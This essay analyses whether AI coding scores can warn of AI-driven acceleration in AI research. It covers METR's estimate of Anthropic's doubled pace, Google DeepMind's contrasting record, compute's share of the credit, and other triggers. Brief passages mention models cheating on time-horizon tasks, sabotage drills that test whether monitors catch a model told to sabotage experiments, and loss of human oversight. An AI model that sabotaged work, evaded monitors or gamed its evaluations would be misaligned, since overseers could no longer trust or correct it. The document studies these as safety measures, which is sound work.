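This strengthens the objection in two ways. A team that tests an idea only on a small model may reject one that would have been very valuable in a large model. And if most past gains came from using a few good designs at ever larger scale, some apparent software progress was really due to more chips and would slow down without them. Epoch AI pointed this out in February 2026, adding that better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. In the October model, counting only the gains that don't depend on scale would cut the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. That is an extreme reading, since the model is about how efficiently AI runs and these figures are about how efficiently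 it is trained.

But Gundlach and colleagues found this by running smaller comparisons and extrapolating, not by training frontier models. A team can do the same with a new idea. If its filter saves 1% in a small model, 3% in one ten times larger and 9% in one a hundred times larger, the trend is a good reason to keep going, even though the first result looked worthless. Testing at three sizes takes more computing power than testing at one, but much less than a frontier run. Some ideas from tiny experiments, such as the Muon optimiser, also work well in larger models.

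This method fails when a problem first appears at full size, as when a training run becomes unstable only across thousands of chips. Frontier code is also much harder to improve than a small exercise. METR thinks agents may find good solutions to textbook training problems without being able to improve algorithms that companies have already optimised heavily. The evidence on scale therefore makes an elasticity near 2.58 hard to believe for frontier research, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is near zero.

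Developers with few chips ought to provide a test of whether computing power for experiments limits progress, since they find experiments harder to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If this limit were a hard one, such companies should fall steadily further behind. But they can also train on the outputs of stronger models, so keeping pace would not prove that they had managed without experiments.

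### A higher coding threshold, or a second measurement

The compute limit might seem to justify a higher coding threshold. If a model that makes research labour ten times as productive only doubles the speed of software progress, developers could wait for a more capable model before strengthening safeguards.

A company's chips can change while its model stays the same. In the case with tenfold labour and an elasticity of 0.5, software progress goes twice as fast. If a new cluster then triples the company's experiment compute, progress goes 4.9 times as fast, but the model's coding score doesn't change. A developer that had raised its coding threshold because chips were short would therefore get no warning from the score, even though it would have known for months when the cluster was due to open.

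Kwa makes a similar point about thresholds for the pace of research. With Greenblatt's shares, AI alone would have to raise labour about 3.5-fold to double the speed of research, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. If compute also grew eightfold over the same two years, research would be 5.1 times as fast by the end (2 × 8^0.45). Actual progress would rise by less, because ideas get harder to find. Still, a test that counts only AI's contribution would reach its twofold threshold when the total speedup was already well above two.

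Coding ability and compute are also linked. In the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. The model assumes there will be no software-only explosion, but it describes the recent past reasonably well. A large purchase of chips can therefore raise coding scores and shorten the queue for experiments at the same time. From outside, the effects can also look like automation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a bigger training run as one alternative explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

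This limit is a reason to track coding ability and compute together. A developer could record how much compute it has for experiments, how much of its cluster runs agents, and how long experiments wait for chips once their code is ready. If coding scores rise while the queue grows, faster coding is probably adding little to research progress. If both the scores and the number of completed experiments rise, or a large cluster is about to open, the developer has good reason to start closer testing at a coding score that would not otherwise trigger it.

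The same figures help in judging how dangerous a stolen model would be. Suppose thieves have a hundredth of the company's experiment compute and get ten times the company's present research labour from the model. At an elasticity of 1, they would make software progress at about 45% of the company's present pace, which would make them a serious rival. At 0.5, they would progress at about 2% of that pace and would hardly be a competitor.

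A shortage of chips is no protection, however, against the loss of human oversight, which can happen even if progress never speeds up.

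## What happened to AI progress as models took over the coding

In 2025 and 2026, models took over most of the programming at the leading AI companies. This gave outsiders something close to a test of the argument for giving coding special weight. If the argument is right, progress should have sped up after the change, and it should have done so at every company where the change happened. Anthropic's records fit the first prediction fairly well, but Google DeepMind's don't clearly fit the second.

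### Code first, then research

Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the company's October filing for its stock-market listing. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks also rose, from 26% to 76% in the six months to May.

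Its share of the research grew later and did not reach the 26% reported in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* until August. The table shows these figures alongside the amount of code each person merged.

| Period | Code per person, compared with before 2025 | Research and the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | Anthropic's capability index starts to rise faster |
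| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | Claude leads under 1% of research and development (February) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic puts the AI-driven speed-up well short of a doubling (April) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 times | Claude leads 26% of research and development (August) |
| October 2026 | no figure | METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before |

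Events happened in roughly the order the argument predicts, except that the index began to climb before most of the increase in code. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in that early rise. On Kwa's reading of the figures, models already wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025. Less than a year later, by October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Coding ability also rose far more than the pace of research did. In an internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That month, Anthropic said the acceleration of its research was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

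### Why developers misjudge their own speed

Much of the evidence for labour uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and their answers can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

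The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't measure how current models affect developers' speed. Its results still show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

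METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the study kept losing the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI saves 10% on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 34, a saving of 39%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial for fear of having to do it by hand, the measured saving is only 10%.

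So the trials became less useful just as the tools improved, and surveys have taken over much of their role. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the value of that work, because they use it for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of the week on normal work and one hour having an AI build a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours to program. The week's output would have taken 59 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report working about 1.5 times as fast. If the dashboard was worth no more than an hour of her normal work, AI added nothing to the value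 of her week.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

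### What the amount of code can show

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but leaves open what the code is worth. Kwa estimates that the eightfold figure for the second quarter implies a labour uplift of about 2.8. Reassuringly, this estimate hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work.

If the elasticity of substitution between coding and thinking is low (0.5), extra code is of little use without extra thinking, so researchers move their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding about 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold. If the elasticity is high (2), researchers spend 83% of their time on code, and AI need only have made coding 4.8 times faster. The labour uplift is nearly the same in both cases, 2.75 at the low elasticity and 2.91 at the high one.

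This agreement is a mathematical coincidence that holds only when output has risen about eightfold. With the 45-fold figure for the third quarter, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of 1, and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. The volume of code is now a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

A rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter is also suspiciously large, since Kwa's extrapolation of the earlier trend reached only a little over 10 by the end of June. Anthropic may have counted code differently in the two figures, or agents may now be producing a lot of low-value code. Kwa has seen such code at METR, where colleagues have had AI build a web interface for a long-running job, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He put the uplift from coding agents in the second quarter at around 2.5, allowing for some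 of this.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

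METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's. METR is unsure how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to other work.

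The part of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Way of measuring | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

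The interval in the top row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR found that most of the alternatives in the middle row fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Every figure is above 1, so some acceleration looks likely, but the benchmarks can't establish a doubling.

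Scores from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR saw these models' scores but did not try the models itself.

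METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means progress is now about 2 times as fast as before, and would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. One researcher's account shows how faster coding could speed up research. He or she told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure for AI's share.

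Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up.

The public therefore has to take a good deal on trust, and there are some reasons to do so. METR controlled its own conclusions and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR's team did not all agree on the doubling, and outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden evidence would persuade a sceptic.

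### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tries to estimate the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Training compute did not grow faster than before, so better methods of using it must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to in order to double the overall pace. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

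Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that compute for experiments kept growing as before. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Greenblatt's shares, which give labour slightly more weight, would lower that to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

Cotra then accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. At double the pace, they use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that speed. After several months, she thinks the necessary uplift might be around tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. No amount of hiring could achieve that, since each researcher would have to get ten days of work done every day.

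Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated that internal models made them work about 12 times faster. But the figure comes from emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. It also measures speed rather than the value of the work. In METR's survey, people's estimates of the increase in value were roughly half to two-thirds of their estimates of the increase in speed. If the same held at Anthropic, the staff's work would be 6 to 8 times as valuable. That would still be a very large uplift, but the two groups use different models and do different work, so the correction is only a rough guide.

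Cotra also argues that the gains could compound. If faster research soon produces models that speed researchers up even more, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff described "signs of life". The extrapolation therefore depends on AI taking over work it had barely begun to do in October.

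### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Cotra's estimate depends on compute for experiments having grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as compute for research. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and their company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

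He uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, AI gets 55% of the credit and chips get 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to compute and leaving 20% unexplained.

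The change greatly affects the uplift Cotra is trying to infer. Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If research compute stayed on its old path, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold under Greenblatt's formula. If the company also raised research compute to 2.5 times what the old path would have given it, labour would only have to rise 2.5-fold, which is about the uplift Kwa estimated in the spring for coding agents alone. Ideas getting harder to find would raise the figure again, but a doubled pace no longer requires an uplift close to tenfold.

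Tadepalli does not have Anthropic's compute figures, so his argument depends on what a sensible company would have done. Its main weakness, which he concedes, is the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. A company that keeps diverting chips from training and paying customers gives up something more valuable each time. But this effect must be strong to support METR's figure, because AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Without that rise, an 80% share would require Anthropic to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli thinks AI companies watch their chips too closely for that.

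Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR also found that experiment compute posed no significant bottleneck for the coming year, which might seem to contradict the researcher, but Tadepalli takes it to mean that Anthropic can get more compute when it needs it.

Tadepalli's split does not settle whether AI caused the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. METR's 80% might then be roughly the share of the acceleration that would disappear without AI, and Tadepalli's 44% the share that AI would have produced without more chips. The lower figure matters more for policy because it implies that limiting research compute, as Tadepalli favours, could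 slow progress considerably even if models kept improving at coding.

Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by publishing how much compute went to research in each quarter since 2024. It has proposed that AI companies regularly report their compute allocation, AI's share of research, and the oversight of agents. But midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how its compute was divided between capabilities and safety.

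### Google DeepMind wrote its code with AI and saw no speed-up

Anthropic's experience alone can't show that AI-written code leads to faster AI progress, because so much else changed at the company over the same period. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too. Yet the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

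A high share of AI-written code is therefore not enough to make progress visibly faster. One likely reason is that people were still closely involved, since about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute to them. If someone has to guide most changes, AI may save a lot of typing but much less of the researchers' attention. Also, most production code runs finished systems, so writing it faster doesn't necessarily lead to more experiments.

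The two companies' results may differ less than they appear to. Each used its own index, and Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later rise look steeper. AI could also have helped Google DeepMind even though its trend stayed steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic's policy allows for this possibility at Anthropic, and does not count it as crossing the threshold.

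A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The steady index is better evidence than an interview remark, because the company can check it against model scores. But an index changes only once new models exist, while someone in Kavukcuoglu's position can see the research as it happens. If he is right, Google DeepMind's next few models should score above the old trend without an unusual increase in compute.

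For now, the comparison favours measuring how much work AI does without people rather than how much code it writes. Both companies would have crossed a threshold set at "AI writes most of the code", but only one has reported a large acceleration.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Over 2026, Anthropic went from clearly saying that the threshold had not been met to saying, with qualifications, that it had.

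| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | AI-driven acceleration is "well short of" a doubling |
| August, public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The central estimate is just below 2, but a higher figure "seems plausible" |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 speeds up research in line with current trends |
| November 2 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
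| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | The company has met it, based on what it expects from future models |

The public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave different impressions. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Although Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, these measurements are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

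This is why METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it did not conclude that the company had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who relied on METR's public assessment of the situation in October, thought it had.

Tadepalli's argument probably makes little difference under Anthropic's policy, which requires automation to account for only a substantial part of the doubling, and 44% is arguably substantial. A stricter rule that counted only AI's own contribution would lead to a different answer, because AI alone would have taken the pace from 1 to about 1.8 by METR's figures, or about 1.4 by Tadepalli's, both less than a doubling.

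The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible because Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.2 covered one model, while its filing covered where the company's research was heading. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the company had not met the other condition, that its models could replace its research staff. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the decision that the model did not trigger the threshold, because METR had estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration only days earlier. His objection shows that a threshold based on the pace of progress is hard to apply in a report on a single model. The pace depends on every model the company uses, as well as its staff and chips, so testing Mythos 5.2 could not have shown whether the company had crossed the threshold.

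Anthropic's filing also leaves out which future models are involved, how much acceleration the company expects from them, and when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

The decision to rely on expectations is easier to defend. In the filing, Anthropic explains that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the company has already done the research that produced it. In the original version of the filing, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had happened before.

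## How well a coding threshold would warn, compared with other triggers

Anthropic learned only after the fact that its research had sped up. A coding threshold is supposed to prevent that kind of delay, and premise 4 is that the threshold would leave a developer enough time to act.

A trigger should provide lead time, the gap between the alarm and the danger. It should also go off for every dangerous model and stay quiet for harmless ones. It should be measurable at a reasonable cost, and neither the company nor the model should be able to game it. Improving a trigger in one respect often makes it worse in another. For example, lowering a coding trigger from 40-hour tasks to 10-hour tasks gives more warning but sets off more false alarms.

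### How much warning a coding trigger gives

Suppose AI could automate research once its time horizon reached 320 hours, or eight working weeks. A developer sets its trigger at one eighth of that, which is 40 hours. If horizons double every 4.2 months, a model needs three doublings to get from 40 hours to 320, so the developer has 12.6 months. In general,

warning = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / trigger level)

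Nobody knows the dangerous level, though. If it is 80 hours, the developer has 4.2 months, and if it is 1,280 hours, the developer has 21. A fourfold error in either direction shifts the date by 8.4 months. Errors of this size are easy to make. In April, Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the horizon needed for full coding automation by two-thirds.

The pace of progress matters as well:

| Doubling time of horizons | Warning if the dangerous level is 320 hours | If it is 80 hours | If it is 1,280 hours |
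|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 7 months | 35 months |
| 4.2 months | 12.6 months | 4.2 months | 21 months |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 10.8 months | 3.6 months | 18 months |
| 2.1 months | 6.3 months | 2.1 months | 10.5 months |

IFP still uses a doubling time of about seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* argues for tenfold growth a year. One commenter on that post expects a slowdown, because the training method behind the recent gains already uses so much computing power that developers can't easily scale it up another hundredfold. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that she wasn't sure how long the trend would continue. The bottom row assumes that automation, the danger being warned about, doubles the pace of progress just as the warning comes, which would halve the time left to prepare.

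In practice the warning would be shorter still. Ability jumps from one model to the next, so a company might go from a 30-hour model to an 80-hour one and have 8.4 months left when it learns that it has passed 40 hours. If it tests only before each public release, it also loses the months when its staff were already using the model. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned about 15 months of progress, more than the whole 12.6-month warning.

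Clymer and colleagues think most of their recommended safeguards take more than two years to prepare. Two years' warning before 320 hours would have required a trigger at about 6 hours, or 1.5 hours to allow for a fourfold error. GPT-5 passed 1.5 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed 6 hours in February 2026. A coding trigger set today is therefore too late for the slowest safeguards, unless the dangerous level is far above 320 hours. It could still prompt work that takes a few months.

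### A superb coder with poor taste and few chips

A coding threshold could raise a false alarm at a start-up that has a small computing cluster and a model that finishes month-long programming tasks but picks bad experiments. The threshold would require the start-up to strengthen its safeguards, even though the poor choice of experiments and a shortage of chips would keep faster coding from speeding up its research much.

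The same model could be much more dangerous in another organisation, where people can provide the research taste and a larger company can provide the chips. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) describes roughly this arrangement at OpenAI. According to an employee, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct. A thief with good researchers and a large cluster could get far more from the start-up's model than the start-up can. A coding score can't capture this difference because it measures only the model, not the organisation using it.

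A false alarm can also become a real one quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, can hold back work that AI has otherwise taken over. Suppose AI instantly does 57 of the 60 hours of work in a project. The three hours left to humans limit the speed-up to twentyfold. If a new model can do those three hours too, the automated share rises only from 95% to 100%, but that limit disappears. The coding score might not change. A developer that has found a coding alarm to be false should therefore keep checking the model's research taste and the size of its own computing cluster.

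### A mediocre coder with excellent taste

The opposite case is a model that programs badly but chooses and designs experiments very well, and leaves the programming to other models. TasteVal's standard set-up already works this way. Some parts of taste involve no programming. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

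A coding threshold applied to one model at a time would miss a model that directs a separate coding model. The company would put strong security around the coding model's weights and might leave the director's weights with ordinary protection. Yet thieves could buy or download a good coding model, and would find the director much harder to replace.

Testing each new model together with the best available coding model would catch a model that can direct a stronger coder, but the score would no longer measure the new model's own ability. Once one strong coder is on the market, every new model would pass the coding test, however poor its judgement. Only a test of judgement would distinguish between them.

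Models with good judgement but weak coding are probably rarer than models with the opposite profile. Good coders with weak judgement, such as Opus 4.5, are easy to produce because a computer can mark code automatically. But a company short of chips has good reason to train a specialised model to rank ideas, and that model wouldn't need to program.

### Whether a coding score adds information

Models that code better also tend to be better at most other things. If coding ability and general ability are correlated closely enough, a coding threshold effectively measures general ability, and a developer could use a broad index such as Epoch AI's instead.

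A high correlation between coding and research ability doesn't settle this, because almost any two abilities that improve every year will correlate. The useful comparison is between models of equal general ability, to see whether the better coder is also the better researcher. Statisticians measure this with a partial correlation. Suppose coding and research ability each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation is

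(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21

Squaring this gives 0.04, so coding would explain only about 4% of the differences in research ability that the general index leaves unexplained. If the correlation between coding and research were 0.95, coding would explain 54%. These figures are invented, but they show that a small change in the raw correlation can turn coding scores from nearly useless to very informative.

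The real evidence is less precise. Hacking and software engineering have improved at similar rates, which fits the idea that both rise with general ability. But OpenAI's agents are far better at some kinds of engineering than at others, so a single general factor can't fully explain their performance.

TasteVal gives the best evidence on research. Assuming coding horizons doubled every 4.2 months throughout, skill at designing experiments rose about 23% with each doubling before December 2025 and has risen 2.6-fold with each doubling since. A developer that had estimated in 2025 which coding score corresponded to expert-level experiment design would have set its trigger far too high. The relationship between experiment-design skill and Epoch AI's general index also changed in December 2025, so a trigger based on that index would have failed too.

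A coding score is good evidence that a more capable model has arrived but poor evidence of how much research that model can do. AI companies could find out whether coding scores improve on general scores as a predictor of research ability by taking models with the same general score and checking whether the better coders do better on real research tasks. Until somebody does this, the main reason to use coding scores is that they are quick to get.

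### The proposal to halt at two months

In May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposed a much stronger use of time horizons. Developers would halt when METR's 50% horizon, measured by an independent body, passed two months. The limit is two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

The proposal grew out of the post's criticism that OpenAI's Critical threshold is late and vague, and leaves OpenAI to judge itself. The system card for GPT-5.5 lists tests by outside organisations for biology and hacking, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, but it makes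 that judgement itself.

A fixed number with an outside referee would be an improvement on both points. The post admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary but defends committing to something concrete in advance. When a commenter argued for stopping immediately, the author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future red line would be more politically acceptable.

The warning time depends on how many hours are in a two-month task. For a doubling time of 3.5 months, the post gives an estimate of "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". That is about right if models' time horizons started at 16 hours and a two-month task is 1,440 hours, counting nights and weekends. But METR counts only working time, and two months of work is about 320 hours, which models would reach in about 15 months.

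METR also can't yet measure a horizon of that length reliably, and the estimate depends heavily on how cheating is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 17 months from the red line if cheating counts as failure, but at most a month away if it counts as success. How the referee scores cheating could therefore decide whether a whole company had to stop work.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon might not show how dangerous a model is. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, whereas a NeurIPS paper also needs a good question and the research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking in their agents. A model could therefore reach two months on METR's tasks without being able to write such a paper, which was the justification for the threshold. Horizons could also jump past two months within one generation if long projects are mostly strings of short jobs, as Cotra suspects,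 and the threshold would then give no warning.

Others doubt that anyone would obey the threshold. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the critic Giansiracusa calls a pause impossible and sees "zero chance" of a slowdown, since Elon Musk would never agree to one. "Zero chance" was too strong, because OpenAI slowed its training in August and Anthropic has since delayed its next model. But those delays were voluntary, and each company could end its own. A halt that binds every developer is much harder to achieve, and the proposal includes no guidance on what a company should do if its competitors ignore the threshold.

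### What else a developer could measure

Measured acceleration is the most direct sign of the danger, but the warning comes late. Suppose an index normally rises one point a month, and any single model's score can be off by three points. After three months at double speed, the index is only three points above the old trend, which could be an error in one score. After nine months it is nine points above, which is hard to dismiss as error, but by then the company has made eighteen months' worth of progress at the old rate.

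Different indexes can also give conflicting results. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Companies may also have reasons to understate or overstate progress. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation to avoid government intervention. But Salvaggio calls an intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and METR's finding of a doubled pace came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

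Company records are another option. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, including these:

- **Researchers' time.** Software records how many hours staff spend writing code, designing experiments or checking AI output.
- **Permissions.** The company lists what agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run.
- **High-stakes decisions.** Staff report how far AI shaped choices such as dividing up computing power.
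- **Defects.** The company counts errors in AI-written code and analyses, and notes whether a person had reviewed them.
- **Sabotage drills.** Engineers tell a model to sabotage an experiment in a sealed copy of the company's systems and see how often the monitors catch it.

The fourteen metrics are more useful in combination than individually. If AI shapes more big decisions while its work contains more defects, the company is probably losing control of its research, even if progress hasn't sped up. No coding test or measure of pace would detect that. But many of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, and some can mislead. For example, the number of researchers may stay high or even rise until just before full automation, because AI makes each person's remaining work more valuable.

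Tests of taste, like coding tests, can warn in advance, and they measure something closer to research. They also cost less than one might expect. At $282 a run, six runs on each of TasteVal's eight tasks cost about $13,500 for a model like Opus 5.5. The 24 experts cost around $220,000, but evaluators can reuse their results for later models. The warning would be somewhat shorter than for coding. TasteVal's scores double every three months, so a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level would give nine months' warning, or anywhere from five to fifteen given the uncertainty in that trend.

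Research compute can give a different kind of early warning. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a company knows well in advance when it will have more chips. It can also see what share of its chips runs its own agents. Outsiders mostly can't see these figures, because companies treat them as highly sensitive.

| Trigger | Warning | Main cause of false alarms | What it could miss | Who can check it |
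|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | Perhaps a year, very uncertain | Good coders that are poor researchers | A model with taste that directs other coders | Anyone with access to the model and good tasks |
| Taste test | Perhaps nine months | Tasks with clearer feedback than real research | Skill at choosing problems | Outside testers, if the tasks stay secret |
| Measured acceleration | None | Hiring, new chips or a few lucky models | Loss of oversight at normal speed | Mostly the company |
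| Records of AI's role | Little | Staff trying out new tools | One last human bottleneck | The company, unless auditors get access |
| Research compute | Months | Chips bought for other work | Better software on the same chips | Mostly the company |

A developer could combine these, but the error rates would depend on how. Suppose a coding test and a taste test each miss 10% of dangerous models, their false-alarm rates are 40% and 20%, and their errors are independent. If the developer acts only when both go off, false alarms fall to 8% but misses rise to 19%. If it acts when either goes off, misses fall to 1% but false alarms rise to 52%. Acting on either test makes sense for steps that burden the developer little, and waiting for both makes sense for some that burden it heavily. Real errors would overlap, since a generally strong model does well on both tests, so combining them would help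 less than in this example.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next

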